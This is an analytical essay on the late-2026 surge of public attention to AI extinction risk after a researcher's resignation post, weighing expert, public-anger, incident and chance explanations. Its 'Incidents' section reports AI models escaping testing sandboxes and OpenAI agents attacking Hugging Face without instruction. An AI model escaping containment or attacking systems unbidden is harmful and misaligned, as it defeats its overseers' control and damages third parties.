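Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. But three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Protesters were still marching on 5 December.

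### How far the warning travelled

Coxon's main post had 86 million views by the morning after he wrote it, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million later that day. The count passed 150 million on 10 September, and a copy of the post in Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026) showed 167 million on 12 September. The count was 169 million on 13 September, and a copy in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) showed the same figure on 15 September.

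About half of the post's views came on the first night, and nearly nine-tenths came within two days. People had almost stopped looking at it by the time Amodei went on CNN.

Journalists compared Coxon with two safety researchers who had resigned in public before him:

| Who resigned | When | The warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
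| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million, or over 7 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 169 million |

The earlier figures are uncertain. Leike's 6.1 million comes from Lichtenberg, whose article discloses that journalists used generative AI as a research tool. paddo gives 6 million, but he also cites Fortune's coverage, so his figure may not be independent. For Sharma, Lichtenberg reports roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million, apparently in the same week. Coxon's audience was far larger by either count, at 169 times Sharma's using the first and 24 times using the second. Coxon also had about 33 times as many reposts, with 164,000 in five days compared with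 Sharma's 5,000 in two.

It's less clear that the three men gave the same warning. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike's best-known line was a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma wrote about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Only Coxon's most quoted line was a warning that readers might be dead by 2030. That line could explain some of the difference in reach, and if it does, the comparison is a poor measure of how the public had changed.

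View counts also get mistaken for numbers of people. PBS carried a story that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but one user can account for several views. The count shows that X displayed the post an unusually large number of times, but not who believed Coxon. About one view in 1,000 led to a repost, and hundreds of thousands of accounts liked or reposted the post.

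A huge audience doesn't guarantee a surge of attention to AI risk either. In February 2026, an AI investor's post about the pace of progress, "Something Big Is Happening", got well over 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026). The investor was not resigning, and a month later the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why everyone had stopped talking about the apocalypse.

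### The argument that experts led it

The argument for expert-led diffusion has three premises:

1. An insider's warning began the surge.
2. Senior colleagues confirmed it, and this made it spread.
3. If they had all kept quiet, there would have been little or no surge.

The timing supports the claim that an insider started the surge, because politicians, newspapers and company heads spent the days after Coxon's warning responding to him by name. But insiders had been giving warnings all year without this result. In one week of February, at least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though one was objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Some of the July signatories were far senior to Coxon, as was Pachocki, who spoke a day before him. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, as Gizmodo noted, and worked on training models rather than safety, so expert standing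 can't explain why his warning had more effect.

Confirmation by colleagues is a more likely explanation. paddo argues that the post spread because of the replies, since companies had met earlier resignations with silence. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Readers can dismiss one departing employee as bitter or mistaken, but not as easily when the head of alignment science agrees with him, gives a number and says there is no plan.

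But paddo gives no hourly figures, so we can't tell whether the post took off before or after the replies. If it took off first, the replies can only have made an existing surge bigger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already confirmed the risk by signing the extinction statement of 2023, though Hubinger's bluntness was new.

The claim that there would have been no surge without the experts is the hardest to test, because a different event might have set one off a month later. But the same surge seems unlikely to have happened that week without them, since so much of it consisted of people arguing about Coxon and Hubinger.

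### Was it staged?

Some critics accept that insiders began the surge but say the insiders planned it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon feared AI long before he joined the companies and belonged to an organised network that helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon's fear was sincere.

Some of the publicity was coordinated. Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* its story in advance, and three accounts that deal with AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suspects that he also asked advocacy groups beforehand to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about superintelligence, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the publicity look like a campaign. Interconnects calls such coordination normal practice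 and believes that nobody involved expected such a response. paddo also considers it an ordinary press embargo.

The newsletter Obsolete replies that no astroturf campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good argument that organisation alone wasn't enough, but it doesn't rule out that organisation gave the post a useful start. Astroturfing is also the wrong word, since Coxon spoke under his own name as an insider and didn't pose as a spontaneous public movement. If Goertzel is right about the network, it is more likely that the surge came from experts and their allies.

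Another charge is that the industry was behind the surge. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writes that technology companies talked the press into weeks of doomsday coverage, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Coxon's actions fit this charge poorly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up a stake in the company whose value he was supposedly raising, and he suggested a ban that would have hurt it. The charge fits Amodei better, because his essay turned the alarm into a proposal under which Anthropic would keep building, but he published it four days after the surge had begun.

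### The argument that public anger made it possible

Lichtenberg makes the main case for this account, starting from the fact that public opinion had turned against data centres before Coxon posted. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which all track that opinion, placed the change in February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI labs were in "full panic" that the public disliked AI and despised data centres.

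There is strong evidence that opinion had turned. The argument also assumes that people angry about data centres were more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. This is plausible, since people who already distrust a company will find it easier to believe that its staff are frightened. But the two dates don't show that the same people were involved. Someone fighting a substation in Pennsylvania may have ignored Coxon, and most people who shared the thread may not have lived near a data centre.

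The account also has to explain why earlier warnings failed, and Lichtenberg's own figures fit it poorly. He says Leike resigned when opposition to data centres barely existed and Sharma resigned almost exactly as opinion turned. Sharma should therefore have had the larger audience, but by Lichtenberg's figures it was about a sixth the size of Leike's. The Deep Dive's higher count would make the two audiences roughly equal, which is still not the expected increase.

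The July letter is a bigger problem for this explanation. Its signatories addressed an equally angry public only six weeks before Coxon did, and no surge followed. Attention also surged without such anger in spring 2023, when, as Lichtenberg himself says, data centres weren't yet a political issue. Anger may have made the 2026 surge larger or made politicians quicker to join in, but it can't explain why the surge began in September.

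If this account is right, the public was a receptive audience, but an independent public movement still didn't cause the surge. No campaign group started it, and tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI only afterwards.

### Incidents and more capable models

Perhaps the same run of events in AI alarmed Coxon, Hubinger and the public, and the experts merely spoke first.

Several events could have prompted the surge. In April, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. In June, the White House forced the company to take two models offline worldwide, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to, and Obsolete dates the wave of alarmed news coverage from the disclosure of that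 attack. On the morning of Coxon's resignation, people on X were saying that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Josh of Arc (2026) in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*. It later emerged that the model had solved only a restricted version.

These events influenced the experts. The July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, and Amodei's essay opens with the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

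It is much less certain that the incidents moved the public directly. Two days after Coxon's post, Axios wrote that most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. Those people were unlikely to have followed a sandbox escape, let alone a result about fluid flow. If the incidents alone had been enough to cause the surge, it should have begun in April, June or July.

Interconnects answers that each event dried out the ground a little more until a spark could start a fire. People had been striking matches for years, and Coxon happened to strike one at the right time. This explanation fits the facts, but it would fit a surge in July or December equally well. It needs evidence that public attention to AI risk was already rising over the summer.

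Testing this account by counting incidents is also tricky. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records Coxon's resignation. A researcher who used such a list to measure outside events would count an expert's warning as an incident, and would find that incidents cause surges even if the warning caused them.

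### Chance

The remaining possibility is that this post, rather than another, spread by luck. Dozens of people had given similar warnings, and one of those warnings was likely to spread eventually. Lichtenberg mentions research in which essentially arbitrary events, such as which accounts happened to share something first, set off cascades.

The size of the gap between Coxon and Leike is not an argument against this. In the self-exciting model of sharing, each outside arrival leads to 10 views in total when the branching number (how many further views each view triggers) is 0.9, and to about 278 when it is 0.9964. An 11% increase in people's tendency to pass a post on would therefore multiply its audience by 28, which is the ratio between Coxon and Leike. A slightly more anxious public could produce that increase, but so could a catchier sentence or a change in what X recommends.

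Luck matters most while a post has few readers. Once a million people have seen it, their individual whims largely cancel out, and its further growth depends on how willing people are to share it and how often the platform shows it to them. A national newspaper and several policy accounts helped Coxon reach more than a few readers from the start, so there was less room for chance than there would be for an unknown user whose post spread without such help.

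Luck on X would explain only the post's number of views, not why senators from both parties, a newspaper and the heads of rival companies responded to it, although a smaller audience might not have got their attention. Interconnects says no one foresaw the post's reach, which may seem to support the luck explanation, but people also fail to foresee many things that have ordinary causes.

### Did attention fall back?

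Attention to Coxon's post collapsed within a week, but coverage of its subject lasted longer. About ten days after the resignation, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of the American public radio programme On the Media, covered the "feverish debate". In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in *The Irish Times* on 22 September, Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage offered too few answers, and Bode was still attacking it two days later. Columnists tend to complain about a subject when it is widely covered, so this is reasonable evidence that the news stayed on it for at least two weeks. The writer Claire Berlinski, however, responding to the essay by Josh of Arc, saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress.

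Search figures for the autumn are scarce and hard to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported on 13 October that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled, while searches for "AI" were falling and the rest of the world showed little interest in the new term. Many of the Americans searching for "super intelligence" were probably looking up the president's phrase rather than the most dangerous kind of AI. Trump was using the phrase as his name for AI in general, and nine days earlier he had announced a task force with those words in its title. The fall in searches for "AI" is also a poor measure of attention to its dangers, since most people who search for "AI" want to use it.

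How far attention to AI risk had fallen by December remains unknown. It had almost certainly come down from the peak, because few subjects stay on front pages for three months. Protests and proposed laws kept it from disappearing, but these reflect what campaigners and politicians were doing, and the wider public may have lost interest. Daily views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, measured against their August baseline, would give a first estimate of the decline. Comparing them with the share of AI news articles that mention extinction would show whether journalists lost interest sooner than their readers.

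### Data that could settle it

Each account of the surge leads to a different expectation about data that someone already holds or could collect:

| Account | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts led | hourly views of Coxon's thread, with the time of each senior colleague's reply | views per hour jump after the replies |
| Public anger made it possible | searches about AI and extinction by region, from before and after 8 September | a larger rise where residents were already fighting data centres |
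| Incidents and models moved everyone | daily searches and page views from April to 8 September | attention rises after each incident, before Coxon posts |
| Chance | X's records of how often it recommended each of several hundred similar warnings | early recommendations predict reach better than the author, the wording or the date |

Researchers could get the data on searches and page views now, though Google's figures would be noisy for rare terms in small regions. X holds the rest of the data, and outsiders can see only fragments of it.

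The regional comparison could mislead. Northern Virginia has many data centres, but also many people who work in technology and politics and would have heard about Coxon whatever they thought of data centres. A fair test would compare places with similar populations, some with a disputed project and some without.

Chughtai's resignation offers an easier check. About a week after Coxon, he gave much the same warning to the same angry public, following the same incidents. If his audience was also enormous, the state of public opinion probably mattered more than anything particular to Coxon. A small audience would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that Coxon had been lucky, that Chughtai's colleagues hadn't backed him as loudly, or that people had already heard the warning.
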